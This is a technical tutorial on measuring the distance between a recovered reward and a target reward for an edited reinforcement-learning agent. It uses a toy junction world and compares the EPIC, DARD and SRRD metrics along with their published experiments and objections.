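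As Skalse and Abate show, requiring the whole reward to have a minimum size doesn't fix this, because a reward can be large from potential shaping alone, which has no effect on behaviour. Researchers should instead look at the part of the reward that does affect behaviour, and report the strength of the agent's preferences, with a margin of error, beside any distance. Here the agent's estimated preference for B over C is 0.30 with a temperature of 2, but resampling the 100 choices would show that it could easily be 0 or negative.

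### What different edits produce

An edit may leave the old behaviour in place in some states. Suppose that, as before, the edited agent seeks B in the first room, but that in the second it still goes to A 91.5% of the time and to B 7.5%. An unrestricted reward fits this behaviour perfectly by favouring B in the first room and A in the second. A reward that must give each place the same value in both rooms assigns equal values to A and B and a value about 7.8 lower to C. It misses the preference for B in the first room and for A in the second, and its distance from the target is moderate.

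An edit can also blend two goals, A and B, in at least two ways. The agent may weigh A against B, in which case a single reward describes it well. Or it may pursue only A in some runs and only B in others. Both kinds of agent produce the same recovered reward if they go to A half the time and B the other half.

Making B harder to reach helps distinguish an agent that weighs the two places from one that switches between goals. Suppose C is closed, the temperature is 2, and each place is worth 9 to an agent that wants it. Adding three steps to the corridor reduces the value of going to B to 9 × 0.9³ ≈ 6.6. The agent that weighs the two places now goes to B only 23% of the time. The agent that switches between goals still goes there 49% of the time, because in half its runs B is the only place it wants.

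Finally, an edit may merely add noise. If the noise acts like a higher temperature, the recovered reward shrinks but keeps its proportions, and the distance doesn't change. If the edit instead makes the agent choose a random move some of the time, the proportions change too. For example, if the B-seeking agent moves randomly at 30% of its choices, it steps ahead 74% of the time, left 15% and right 11%, which gives estimated values of 3.9 for B, 0.7 for A and 0 for C.

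The recovered reward still correctly ranks B highest, but it undervalues A relative to B. Under the target reward, going to A is better than a 30% chance of B and a 70% chance of C, since 4 is more than 0.3 × 9 = 2.7. Under the recovered reward, the gamble is better, since 0.3 × 3.9 ≈ 1.2 is more than 0.7. The measured distance would therefore be above 0 even though the agent's goal is exactly right.

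### Tests that a goal can fail

The useful tests are predictions that could be wrong. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (Tran, Bui and Mai, 2026), a review of research on travel choices, separates three kinds of evidence. Held-out journeys test how well a model predicts, and new settings test whether it transfers. Only interventions, or data generated from a known reward, can show whether the recovered reward is correct.

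Researchers infer a reward from some layouts, compute the policy it implies in held-out layouts, and score that policy by the average log-probability it gives to the agent's actual moves. The reward has to be defined in terms of things that exist in the new layouts, such as places or objects. A table of log-policy rewards for the old states has no entries for new states, so it can't be used to predict moves there.

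With three moves available, guessing at random scores log(1/3) ≈ −1.10. Suppose researchers infer the target reward from the first room and use it to predict the random moves in the second. The average score is

(log 0.915 + log 0.075 + log 0.010) / 3 ≈ −2.4

which is much worse than guessing. If the agent has the skill to cope with the new layouts, a failure like this shows that the reward summarises the recorded layouts without describing a goal the agent pursues elsewhere.

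*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts Kenton and colleagues' (2023) definition of an agent as a system that would change its policy if it knew its actions had different effects. This suggests testing the edited agent by changing what an action does and checking whether the agent responds as its recovered reward predicts.

Suppose a step ahead now reaches the corridor only 40% of the time and otherwise slides the agent into C. The value of stepping ahead under the target reward falls from 9 to 0.4 × 9 = 3.6, just below the 4 for A. A soft-optimal agent with that reward and a temperature of 2 should now step ahead 42% of the time and left 51%. If the edited agent can detect the change and still steps ahead 91.5% of the time, the target reward does not explain its behaviour.

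A failed prediction may also come from the inference method. Skalse and Abate prove that even with the correct behavioural model, two rewards that fit the old record equally well can be at the maximum distance of 1 under any other dynamics. Researchers should therefore check whether a single reward of the permitted form fits both records. If none does, the agent doesn't have a stable goal of that form. The unedited agent is a useful control. If it gives up its route to A when that route becomes risky, but the edited agent keeps stepping ahead, the edit is probably acting on moves and not on the goal.

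Researchers can infer a reward from each half of the record and measure the distance between the two, but the result depends on how they divide the record. If they split the runs from the two original rooms at random and require one reward for both rooms, each half gives a value of about 2.6 for B, 0.3 for A and 0 for C. The halves agree closely, so the agent's random behaviour in the second room goes unnoticed. Splitting by room instead reveals a strong preference for B in one half and none in the other.

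Splitting the record into random halves is still useful because it shows how much disagreement to expect from sampling error. If the rewards inferred from different rooms, or from early and late steps, clearly differ by more than that, no single reward of the permitted form explains the record. Agreement is weaker evidence of goal-seeking, since a consistent habit also produces the same inferred reward in both parts.

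*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares two ways of predicting a system's moves. The "device" description involves no reward; a device just reacts to its immediate surroundings. In the paper's grid world, its choice depends only on its last move and what is in the cell ahead. An "agent" takes the best move towards one of four coloured balloons, except for occasional errors at an unknown rate. Starting from equal odds, the paper uses Bayes' rule to calculate which description is more probable.

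The table shows the negative log-likelihood of several paths under each description. A lower value means a better fit, and a difference of 1 changes the odds by a factor of about 2.7.

| Path | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| To a balloon in 66 steps, when 36 were enough | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Heading for one balloon, then another | 64.5 | 92.1 |
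| The same path, if the agent may switch goals | 64.5 | 30.3 |
| 100 random steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

On the path with two targets, the device description easily beat the goal-seeking description when only one goal was allowed. Allowing occasional switches between goals reversed the result. An edited agent that seems better described as a device may therefore have more than one goal, which matters when testing edits that blend goals.

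The formulas are simple enough to apply to the junction world. If a device faces the same surroundings n times and makes each of three moves n₁, n₂ and n₃ times, the probability of the sequence is

2! × n₁! × n₂! × n₃! / (n + 2)!

For an agent with a given goal that makes the best move m times out of n, the probability is

(1/2)ⁿ⁻ᵐ / [(n + 1) × C(n, m)]

where C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose m items from n. The factor of 1/2 appears because each error could be either of two moves.

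Suppose the edited agent goes to B eight times and to A twice. The device formula gives 0.00034, and the agent formula, averaged over two possible goals, A and B, gives 0.00026. The device value is slightly higher, so ten choices at one junction are no evidence of a goal. If the agent behaves the same way in five layouts that look different, the device formula needs new probabilities for each layout, while the agent formula keeps one goal and one error rate, so the odds become about 215 to 1 in favour of the agent.

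If a reward-free description predicts the edited agent's moves as well as the recovered reward does, there is no reason to say the edit created a goal. The result depends on which reward-free descriptions and goals researchers include, and it concerns only how best to predict the system. Orseau and colleagues note that a thermostat is about equally easy to describe as reacting to the temperature or as trying to control it. They also regard the network that chose moves for the Go program AlphaGo as best described by the goal of winning, even when it reacts to each position without searching ahead. If an edited agent is near such a tie, testing it in a layout where reaching B requires first moving away from it will help more than running it again in the old layouts.

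## EPIC: comparing rewards across all possible dynamics

If a recovered reward predicts the edited agent's choices in new layouts, the next step is to measure how far it is from the target reward. Gleave and colleagues developed Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), which measures this distance without training a policy. EPIC first canonicalises both rewards to remove potential-based shaping, then measures the correlation between them, which removes differences in scale. Neither stage uses the environment's dynamics.

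### Cancelling the potential

Researchers first choose one distribution over states and one over actions. Let S and S′ be two states drawn independently from the first, and let A be an action drawn from the second. The canonicalised reward is

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γE[R(s′, A, S′)] − E[R(s, A, S′)] − γE[R(S, A, S′)]

The second term is the discounted average reward for going from s′ to a random state, and the third subtracts the average reward for going from s to a random state. The last term is the same for every transition and centres the result on zero.

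Now add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to every reward, and let m be the average potential. The four terms change as follows:

| Term | Change |
|---|---|
| R(s, a, s′) | γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) |
| γE[R(s′, A, S′)] | γ²m − γΦ(s′) |
| −E[R(s, A, S′)] | Φ(s) − γm |
| −γE[R(S, A, S′)] | γm − γ²m |

The changes sum to zero, so a shaped reward has the same canonicalised form as the original. The last row relies on S and S′ having the same distribution.

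The five states of the junction world are the junction, the corridor, A, B and C. The target reward depends only on the state the agent enters, so canonicalising it subtracts its average, which is (10 + 4)/5 = 2.8 if all states are equally likely. Entering B then gives 7.2, entering A gives 1.2 and entering any other state gives −2.8.

The shaped version from earlier, with a potential of 3 at the junction and 6 in the corridor, gave 2.4 for stepping into the corridor. Its average reward is −1.58 for leaving the corridor, 1.42 for leaving the junction and 2.62 overall. The canonicalised reward for stepping into the corridor is therefore

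2.4 + 0.9 × (−1.58) − 1.42 − 0.9 × 2.62 = −2.8

which matches the target.

### The Pearson distance

The second stage compares the canonicalised rewards on transitions drawn from a coverage distribution. If their correlation is ρ, the Pearson distance is

D = √((1 − ρ)/2)

The distance is 0 when the canonicalised rewards are perfectly positively correlated, about 0.71 when they are uncorrelated, and 1 when one is the negative of the other. It equals half the root-mean-square difference between the two canonicalised rewards after rescaling each to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so it satisfies the triangle inequality.

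Small distances can look larger than they are. A correlation of 0.99 gives a distance of 0.07, and a correlation of 0.9 gives 0.22.

Adding a constant to every reward also leaves the correlation unchanged. This is harmless when runs never end, as Gleave and colleagues assume, but when runs do end, the constant can change which policy is best. Subtracting 10 from every reward in the junction world changes the return for B to −10 and the return for A to −6. The best policy now goes to A, yet the EPIC distance from the target is still 0. To avoid this, researchers can treat a finished run as staying forever in the place where it ended, define a reward for staying there, and include those transitions in the coverage distribution.

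### Estimating the distance from samples

In a small world, researchers can calculate the distance exactly. Otherwise, Gleave and colleagues estimate it in four steps:

1. Draw a batch of transitions (s, a, s′) from the coverage distribution.
2. Draw a second batch of actions and next states from the canonicalisation distributions.
3. For each transition in the first batch, estimate the averages in the formula by evaluating the reward from s and from s′ with every pair in the second batch. The last term can be left out because a constant doesn't affect the correlation.
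4. Calculate the correlation between the two canonicalised rewards, and from it the distance.

The number of reward evaluations grows with the product of the batch sizes. The original experiments used 32,768 samples in each batch, which requires about a billion evaluations. In a simple task, 25 comparisons took just under two hours with 30 random seeds. A quicker version, with 4,096 samples per batch and three seeds, took 17 seconds, and its 95% confidence intervals were at most 0.023 wide. Gleave and colleagues estimate that training policies on the same rewards would take about four hours, even with three seeds.

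### The regret bound

Let π₁ be an optimal policy for reward R₁ and π₂ an optimal policy for R₂. Gleave and colleagues prove that the regret of using π₂ when R₁ is the true reward satisfies

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ 16K‖R₁‖D / (1 − γ)

Here ‖R₁‖ is the root-mean-square size of the reward, and K measures how well the coverage distribution represents the two policies. For every transition, K times its probability under the coverage distribution must be at least the probability that either policy makes that transition at any given step. If a policy uses a transition that the coverage distribution leaves out, no K is large enough and the bound doesn't apply.

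The factor of 16 comes from three steps in the proof:

- For any one policy, the returns under two rewards differ by at most K/(1 − γ) times the average absolute difference between the rewards on the coverage distribution. The regret involves two such differences, which gives a factor of 2.
- Once both rewards are canonicalised and rescaled, their average absolute difference is at most 2D. This gives another factor of 2.
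- Undoing the rescaling multiplies the result by the size of the canonicalised reward, which is at most four times that of the original.

The bound implies that the regret goes to 0 as the distance does, whichever of the two rewards is the true one. But the bound is often too loose to be useful at the distances researchers measure. The junction world has 5 × 3 × 5 = 75 combinations of state, action and next state. If coverage is uniform, K is 75 because the best policy makes some transitions with certainty. With ‖R₁‖ ≈ 4.8 and γ = 0.9, the bound is about 57,800 × D. No policy in this world can have a regret above 9, so the bound is informative only if D is below 0.00016.

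Skalse and colleagues point out in their STARC paper that some of EPIC's theory fails if the coverage distribution differs from the one used to canonicalise. The two match only if the states, actions and next states in the coverage distribution are drawn independently, which produces many impossible transitions. In most of their experiments, Gleave and colleagues used transitions recorded from real runs, which aren't drawn this way.

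### Equivalent and inequivalent rewards in simple tasks

Gleave and colleagues first tested EPIC on rewards they wrote by hand for a 3 × 3 grid. Two of them, "Sparse" and "Dense", look very different, but the EPIC distance between them was 0 because one is a scaled and shaped version of the other.

Two other rewards, "Path" and "Cliff", have the same optimal policy if every move succeeds, so training a policy on each could suggest that they are equivalent. If the agent may slip, the optimal policy under Cliff walks along the top row, which has a penalty of 1, to stay away from a cliff with a penalty of 4. The optimal policy under Path still takes the middle row. EPIC detected the difference without any data from a slippery grid, giving the two rewards a distance of 0.27.

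Correlating the returns of whole runs is a natural alternative to EPIC that doesn't reliably remove shaping. Shaping changes a run's return by an amount that depends on where the run starts, so random starting states can distort the correlation. In a task where a point moves along a line, the distance between two equivalent rewards was 0.56 with this method and less than 0.001 with EPIC.

### Mirage and the choice of coverage

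The experiment most relevant to an edited agent used PointMaze, the task where adversarial IRL produced poor rewards. Gleave and colleagues compared several rewards with the true reward, using transitions from a random policy, an expert policy, and a mixture that switches between the two during a run. They also trained new policies on each reward, both in the original maze and in one with the wall moved. The table shows distances multiplied by 1,000.

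| Reward | Random | Expert | Mixture | Return, original maze | Return, wall moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from reward labels | 36 | 34 | 26 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Learned from comparisons of runs | 69 | 100 | 57 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| Adversarial IRL, state-only | 572 | 520 | 404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| Adversarial IRL, state and action | 776 | 930 | 894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| Mirage | 17 | 0.05 | 397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

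Policies trained on the true reward scored −5.2 and −6.6. The four learned rewards ranked in the same order under all three kinds of coverage, and low distances corresponded to good returns even after the wall moved.

Gleave and colleagues designed the Mirage reward to make EPIC fail. It is identical to the true reward except near one state on the far side of the wall, where it is higher than at the goal. A policy trained on Mirage does very badly. The expert almost never goes near that state, so Mirage looked almost identical to the true reward on the expert's transitions. The problem showed up only on transitions from the mixture, which often got round the wall and then wandered.

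Confidence intervals don't reliably reveal this. With random moves, the 95% interval for Mirage ran from 3 to 35, wide enough to raise suspicion. With the expert's transitions it ran from 0.02 to 0.09, so repeating the measurement would have made researchers more confident in the wrong answer.

An edited agent could have the same fault if it heads for B on its usual routes but still seeks A in a distant corner. The measured distance then depends on how often the coverage distribution samples that corner. Suppose the recovered reward matches the target except on a few transitions, where it is higher by ten times the target's standard deviation. Ignoring the effect on canonicalisation, the distance is about 0.02 if these are one in 100,000 transitions, 0.15 if they are one in 1,000 and 0.54 if they are one in 20.

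Researchers should therefore draw the coverage distribution from more than the edited agent's own runs, for example by adding the unedited agent's runs, random moves and unusual starting points. The record used for IRL also has to include the corner, or the recovered reward there will be a guess.

Coverage can also be too broad or badly placed. When Gleave and colleagues confined the sampled runs to a small area away from the goal, the reward learned from labels scored 705, about what an unrelated reward would score. When they drew states, actions and next states independently from the random policy's runs, as the theory requires, the same learned reward scored 128 instead of 36. Policies trained on it were almost as good as those trained on the true reward, so much of that increase probably came from transitions no agent could make.

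A small distance isn't necessary for good performance either. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) measured EPIC distances for methods that revise a reward over several rounds, using 1,024 transitions from a competent policy. The rank correlation between a reward's distance from the reference reward and its benchmark score was −0.08 across one set of tasks and +0.08 across another, although it reached 0.4 in either direction on individual tasks. The weak overall correlation may be partly because a competent policy covers a narrow range of transitions. Rewards that express different preferences can also train equally successful policies, as Path and Cliff do when there is no slipping.

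### Scoring transitions that cannot occur

Canonicalisation averages rewards over moves from s and s′ to states drawn at random, and most of these moves are impossible, even if the coverage distribution contains only real moves. For example, in a maze of 100 squares where the agent can stay or move to one of four neighbours, at most 5% of the pairs of squares are possible moves.

Gleave and colleagues deliberately included transitions that are impossible in training, because they may become possible later, for example if a wall comes down or the floor becomes slippery. EPIC can detect differences that would matter under such changes only if both rewards have meaningful values for the new transitions.

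A target reward written by hand usually gives sensible values to impossible transitions, but a recovered reward may not. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* objects that canonicalisation evaluates learned rewards outside their training data, where their values are inaccurate. A few isolated errors do little harm. With uniform distributions in the junction world, an error of 10 on one impossible transition changes the adjustment to any other reward by less than 0.8. But demonstrations provide no evidence about impossible transitions, so IRL's errors there may be numerous and systematic.

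The log-policy reward shows how much this can matter. Its values for the three moves at the junction rank all policies correctly, and we can set it to 0 everywhere else. But if the coverage distribution weights the four possible moves equally, the reward's EPIC distance from the target is 0.72, about the same as an unrelated reward's.

The log-policy reward is 0.72 from the target because it depends only on the move, not on where the move leads, so stepping ahead would still give −0.18 if it led to A. A version of the target shaped by the potential of the actual next state would have the same values on the four possible moves and a distance of 0. The score of 0.72 wrongly suggests a problem with behaviour in the original maze, but it is a fair warning about the rearranged one, where the log-policy reward sent the agent to A.

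Researchers can avoid scoring impossible transitions if both rewards depend only on the state the agent enters. Canonicalisation then only subtracts an average, which doesn't affect the correlation. *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses this simplification for tasks with a goal state, and *Reward Prediction with Factorized World States* (2026) calculates the distance directly from the correlation.

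Even with this restriction, researchers have to choose an arbitrary reward for entering C in the junction world. If they choose 4 instead of 0, the rewards for entering A and B become 8 and 14.4. The predicted behaviour stays the same, but the EPIC distance from the target rises from 0 to 0.14. The two rewards would lead to different behaviour if the agent could choose not to enter any of the three places. Since researchers can't tell from the record which reward is right, they should ideally report how much the distance changes under other choices.

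### Objections to EPIC

Skalse and colleagues raise two main theoretical objections to EPIC. The first is that its regret bound measures lost return relative to the size of the reward function, ‖R₁‖, when it should use the gap in return between the best and worst policies. This gap can be small even when ‖R₁‖ is very large, because the reward can be large on transitions that make no difference to any policy. They prove that, whatever the environment's dynamics, two rewards can be arbitrarily close under EPIC even though the best policy for one is the worst for the other.

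For example, the target reward and its negative are 1 apart. If both gain 1,000 for the impossible move from C to the corridor, they still rank all policies in opposite orders, but their distance falls to 0.02 with uniform coverage of all pairs of states. Limiting coverage to the four possible moves raises the distance only to 0.05, because canonicalisation still averages over the impossible move.

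The second objection is that the EPIC distance can be positive even if two rewards rank policies identically under any dynamics. In Skalse and colleagues' example, only one action in one state is rewarded. The first reward gives 1 if that action leaves the agent in place and a small positive amount if it takes the agent to a second state, while the second reward swaps these values. Under any fixed dynamics, the action's expected reward is either positive under both rewards or zero under both, and everything else gives nothing. Both rewards therefore favour taking the action as much as possible, but the EPIC distance between them is positive.

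This example only works if the agent has nothing else to pursue. If another action were also rewarded, the agent would have to weigh the two actions, and the two reward functions could favour different behaviour under some dynamics. The example still shows that EPIC can assign a nonzero distance to reward functions that favour the same behaviour under all dynamics.

False alarms are more common when the dynamics are fixed, because EPIC doesn't remove S′-redistribution. Skalse and colleagues generated random environments with 32 states and four actions, and compared distances with regret for 49,152 pairs of rewards. The correlation was 0.778 for EPIC and 0.856 for the equivalent version of STARC. When they kept EPIC's canonicalisation but weighted each transition by its probability in the later steps of the calculation, the correlation rose to 0.823. More than half of EPIC's disadvantage in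 this test disappeared once impossible transitions no longer counted directly in the comparison.

False alarms are the more likely problem for an edited agent. Researchers write the target reward, so they can avoid putting enormous values on impossible moves, but they have much less control over the values IRL returns for those moves.

However, the test with random environments measured regret under known, fixed dynamics, and Gleave and colleagues built EPIC for unknown future dynamics. They also point out that no distance can guarantee that a large value means high regret in every environment. For example, if the next state is random whatever the agent does, all policies are equally good and regret is always 0. EPIC is a poor choice if researchers only need to know whether the edited agent ranks policies correctly in the maze they tested. It is more useful for asking whether the agent would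 still head for B after someone moves the walls, provided that the recovered reward comes from records of several layouts and is defined in terms of places.

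## DARD and SRRD: comparing rewards on transitions that can occur

*Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, by Wulfe and colleagues, introduced the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD). DARD takes most of its transitions from a model of the environment, so it relies less on a recovered reward's values for impossible moves. Nyanhongo and colleagues later developed the Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance (SRRD) for cases where reward values are known for only a small sample of transitions. Both methods change EPIC's canonicalisation but keep its Pearson distance.

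### How DARD changes the canonicalisation

The two canonicalised rewards look almost the same:

EPIC: R(s, a, s′) + γE[R(s′, A, S′)] − E[R(s, A, S′)] − γE[R(S, A, S′)]

DARD: R(s, a, s′) + γE[R(s′, A, S″)] − E[R(s, A, S′)] − γE[R(S′, A, S″)]

In EPIC, S and S′ can be any states, but in DARD, S′ is a state that can follow s, and S″ is a state that can follow s′. A transition model, which may be a simulator or a learned network, supplies both. The table shows how adding the shaping term γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to every reward changes each DARD term.

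| DARD term | Transitions it uses | Change due to shaping |
|---|---|---|
| R(s, a, s′) | The one being scored | γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) |
| γE[R(s′, A, S″)] | Possible moves from s′ | γ²E[Φ(S″)] − γΦ(s′) |
| −E[R(s, A, S′)] | Possible moves from s | Φ(s) − γE[Φ(S′)] |
| −γE[R(S′, A, S″)] | Moves from S′ to S″, some of them impossible | γE[Φ(S′)] − γ²E[Φ(S″)] |

The changes sum to zero even if the transition model is wrong, but only because the last term pairs S′ with S″, which follows s′ rather than S′. For the step from the junction into the corridor, S′ can be the corridor, A or C, while S″ is always B. The last term therefore includes rewards for moving to B from A and from C, moves no agent can make. Wulfe and colleagues argue that such moves are at least closer to possible ones than the moves EPIC uses.

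Rewards on impossible moves can still affect the DARD distance a great deal. The log-policy reward ranks policies correctly, but its distance from the target is 0.73 under DARD and 0.72 under EPIC. If the target reward gave 0 for every impossible move, as the log-policy reward does here, the DARD distance would fall to 0.23 with no change in the agent's behaviour.

### Bouncing Balls and Reacher

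Wulfe and colleagues tested DARD in two simulated environments. In Bouncing Balls, the agent steers towards a goal while avoiding other moving balls. In Reacher, a robot arm reaches for a target. They compared the true reward with five others:

- **Shaped:** the true reward with potential shaping.
- **Noisy:** the shaped reward for possible transitions and random noise for impossible ones.
- **Regression:** a network trained on labelled rewards for real transitions.
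- **Shuffled regression:** the same, but trained on the mismatched transitions that EPIC uses.
- **Preferences:** a network trained on comparisons between runs.

They repeated the whole procedure, from collecting data to training a policy on each reward, with five random seeds. The table shows average distances from the true reward, multiplied by 1,000, on transitions from an agent acting at random. The returns are those of the newly trained policies under the true reward.

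| Reward | Balls: DARD | Balls: EPIC | Balls: return | Reacher: DARD | Reacher: EPIC | Reacher: return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0 | 0 | 9.6 | 0 | 0 | 82.4 |
| Shaped | 0 | 0 | 12.0 | 0 | 0 | 78.4 |
| Noisy | 0 | 642 | 12.2 | 0 | 529 | 83.4 |
| Shuffled regression | 12 | 14 | 11.9 | 31 | 27 | 80.4 |
| Regression | 28 | 690 | 12.0 | 50 | 182 | 82.3 |
| Preferences | 110 | 697 | 10.8 | 64 | 165 | 32.8 |

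In Bouncing Balls, the regression reward's EPIC distance from the true reward was 690, almost as large as an unrelated reward's, although policies trained on the regression reward did well. Training the network on EPIC's mismatched transitions reduced the distance to 14, so the impossible transitions were the cause of the large distance. The effect was this large partly because Wulfe and colleagues gave the Bouncing Balls networks input features that they expected to cause trouble on impossible transitions. In Reacher, where the networks had ordinary inputs, the regression reward's EPIC distance was 182.

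Reacher is the more worrying case for EPIC, which ranked the preference reward (return 33) as closer to the true reward than the regression reward (return 82). But the standard errors of the two distances are about 4 and 11, and on an expert's transitions the distances were 170 and 175. It is probably fairer to conclude that EPIC didn't distinguish the two rewards than that it reliably reverses their order.

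DARD ranked the two rewards correctly with both kinds of coverage, but the gap was small. On random transitions, the reward that trained good policies and the one that trained bad policies differed by only 0.014 on a scale from 0 to 1. On the expert's transitions, the distances were 184 for the good reward and 251 for the bad one. The good reward's distance on the expert's transitions was nearly three times the bad reward's distance on random ones, so researchers can compare DARD distances for an edited and a retrained agent only if they use the same coverage for both.

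Replacing the exact transition model with a learned network barely changed the distances in most cases. The exception was Reacher with the expert's transitions, where the regression reward's distance fell from 184 to 143. The learned model tended to predict next positions too far from the target, where the reward was easier to get right.

Such errors can hide real differences between rewards. If a transition model of driving never predicts a collision, two rewards that disagree only about collisions may look equivalent, unless the recorded transitions include some collisions. This is rarely a problem for a maze agent, because researchers can use the maze's own simulator. They can also run DARD once for each layout they care about, since a score calculated for one layout does not apply to another.

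None of the learned rewards in these experiments came from IRL. The regression and preference networks learned from explicit information about the true reward, whereas a reward inferred from behaviour may have larger errors on the possible transitions too.

### Noise and missing comparisons

DARD did badly in PointMaze. The DARD distance between a reward learned from labels and the true reward was 195 on random transitions and 480 on the expert's, while the EPIC distances were 15 and 34. DARD did badly because the time steps were too short. The point moves so little in one step that all the transitions available from a state have nearly the same reward. When Wulfe and colleagues made each step five times as long, the DARD distances fell to 16 and 48.

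If a reward depends only on the state the agent enters, the second and fourth terms of the DARD formula cancel. DARD then subtracts the average reward of the states that can follow s, leaving the difference between a move's reward and those of its alternatives. Suppose a reward has a standard deviation of 1 across the maze, but only 0.01 among the moves available from any one state. An error of about 0.01 in the recovered reward would give an EPIC distance of about 0.005, but a DARD distance of nearly 0.4.

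This is a risk in mazes with a single reward at the goal, because nearly every move has the same target reward as its alternatives. Across most of the maze, DARD therefore has only small errors in the recovered reward to compare. Including many transitions near A, B and C in the coverage distribution would help.

Subtracting the average of the alternatives can also remove information that matters. In the one-way corridor, entering B is the only possible move, so its canonicalised reward is 0 whatever reward B gives. Consider a reward that gives 4 for A and nothing for B. If the coverage distribution contains only possible moves, the DARD distance between this reward and the target is 0. However, the best policy for this reward goes to A and has a regret of 5. The EPIC distance between the same two rewards is 0.68. If the agent could turn back in the corridor, DARD would compare entering B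 with turning back, and the distance would be 0.54.

### The objections of Skalse and colleagues

Skalse and colleagues point out that nobody has proved a regret bound for DARD, so a small distance might not guarantee a small loss of return. The corridor example shows that when coverage is limited to possible moves, no bound that shrinks to 0 with the distance can hold, because the distance in that example is 0 and the regret is 5.

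Their next objection is that DARD's canonicalised reward is not a shaped version of the original. EPIC's differs from the original only by shaping and a constant, so it always favours the same policies. The last term in DARD depends on s and s′ together, whereas a potential depends on only one state. It is therefore unclear whether DARD's canonicalised reward ranks policies in the same way as the original. Canonicalising it a second time may also change it.

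They also give an example in which DARD is positive for two rewards that order all policies identically. Three states form a loop, and both available actions move the agent to the next state. Both rewards are 0 for every possible transition. For impossible transitions, one reward gives 1 for the first action and 0 for the second, and the other does the reverse. The agent's actions don't affect its return under either reward, so the rewards should be equivalent.

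This example depends on how Skalse and colleagues define DARD. They draw s and s′ independently when comparing the canonicalised rewards, so the comparison directly includes impossible transitions. Wulfe and colleagues compare rewards on recorded transitions. With that choice, both canonicalised rewards in the loop are 0 everywhere, so the correlation is undefined. The general complaint still holds, because the log-policy reward was 0.73 from the target even when the coverage distribution contained only possible moves.

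The same difference in definition affects the experiment with random environments, where DARD's correlation with regret was 0.782 and EPIC's was 0.778. This result gives DARD almost no advantage, although *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, describes it as the more predictive of the two. Apart from the definition, the gap is probably small because the rewards in this experiment were not learned, so they had no mistakes on impossible transitions for DARD to avoid.

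### SRRD's extra terms

Some IRL methods produce reward values only for transitions in the record. The usual way of estimating EPIC adds up the available rewards and divides by the number needed for complete coverage, so missing rewards count as 0. Nyanhongo and colleagues illustrate the resulting error with eight states and 1,000 randomly shaped versions of one reward. The canonicalised value of a chosen transition should always be 0, and it was with complete data. Its standard deviation was 2.84 with a third of the transitions missing and 7.36 with 77% missing.

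SRRD uses six groups of states:

- S₁ can follow s′, and S₅ can follow S₁.
- S₂ can follow s without ending the run, and S₆ can follow S₂.
- S₃ contains all the states where sampled transitions start, and S₄ all the states that follow them.

The canonicalised reward is

R(s, a, s′) + γE[R(s′, A, S₁)] − E[R(s, A, S₂)] − γE[R(S₃, A, S₄)]

+ γ²E[R(S₁, A, S₅)] − γE[R(S₂, A, S₆)] + γE[R(S₃, A, S₆)] − γ²E[R(S₄, A, S₅)]

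The first line combines DARD's averages over nearby moves with an average over the whole sample, as in EPIC. By itself it would not remove shaping. It would leave

γ²E[Φ(S₁)] − γE[Φ(S₂)] + γE[Φ(S₃)] − γ²E[Φ(S₄)]

The four terms on the second line cancel these leftovers, and the new potentials they bring in cancel each other:

| Added term | Cancels a leftover | Brings in |
|---|---|---|
| γ²E[R(S₁, A, S₅)] | −γ²E[Φ(S₁)] | +γ³E[Φ(S₅)] |
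| −γE[R(S₂, A, S₆)] | +γE[Φ(S₂)] | −γ²E[Φ(S₆)] |
| γE[R(S₃, A, S₆)] | −γE[Φ(S₃)] | +γ²E[Φ(S₆)] |
| −γ²E[R(S₄, A, S₅)] | +γ²E[Φ(S₄)] | −γ³E[Φ(S₅)] |

Only the last two added terms pair states that may have no transition between them. Even for these terms, the sample should contain some of the transitions needed, because S₂ is a subset of S₃ and S₁ is a subset of S₄.

Nyanhongo and colleagues prove a bound on the shaping that remains when those mismatched transitions are missing and all the others are available. If M is the largest potential and Z is the largest unshaped reward in the sample, the relative shaping error is at most M/(3Z) for SRRD, 2M/(3Z) for DARD and M/Z for EPIC.

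The proof doesn't quite establish that SRRD is three times as robust as EPIC, despite these figures. The surviving shaping is at most 2M for all three methods. The proof divides this by the largest possible size of the canonicalised reward, which grows with the number of terms in the formula and is 6Z for SRRD, 3Z for DARD and 2Z for EPIC. A formula with more terms therefore gets a better bound even if its canonicalised rewards are no larger in practice. Nyanhongo and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds may not predict the order of performance.

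SRRD has a regret bound of the same form as EPIC's, but with a factor of 32 instead of 16. The proof assumes that S₃ and S₄ have the same distribution, which makes SRRD's canonicalised reward a shaped version of the original, apart from a constant. SRRD also keeps the value of B in the one-way corridor, because the average reward after s′ no longer cancels.

### Tests on sparse samples

In their first experiment, Nyanhongo and colleagues compared samples from a reward with samples from a shaped version of it, so the correct distance was always 0. They used a 20 × 20 grid and a grid version of Bouncing Balls. Over 200 trials at each sample size, SRRD approached 0 with fewer transitions than DARD or EPIC needed. When the agent could move only to neighbouring squares, less than 10% of all conceivable transitions were available, and EPIC did hardly better than a correlation without canonicalisation.

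This shows that SRRD is better at recognising equivalent rewards in these grids. It can't show whether SRRD also distinguishes different rewards, since a distance that always returned 0 would have got a perfect score. The advantage also depends on shaping being the main difference between the samples. Adding random noise of up to five times the largest reward made all the methods perform about equally badly. Errors in a reward recovered by IRL are unlikely to be pure shaping.

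A smaller test used adversarial IRL to infer a reward from an agent that tended to move diagonally across a 15 × 15 grid, then compared two shaped samples of that reward. Even with every possible transition included, the SRRD distance was about 0.58. It ranged from 0.56 to 0.64 depending on how the transitions were sampled, while EPIC and DARD gave 0.63 to 0.70. The researchers treat 0.58 as the benchmark for judging the sampled distances. Two versions of the same reward should be 0 apart, so a score of 0.6 for an edited agent in a test like this might not be evidence of a wrong goal.

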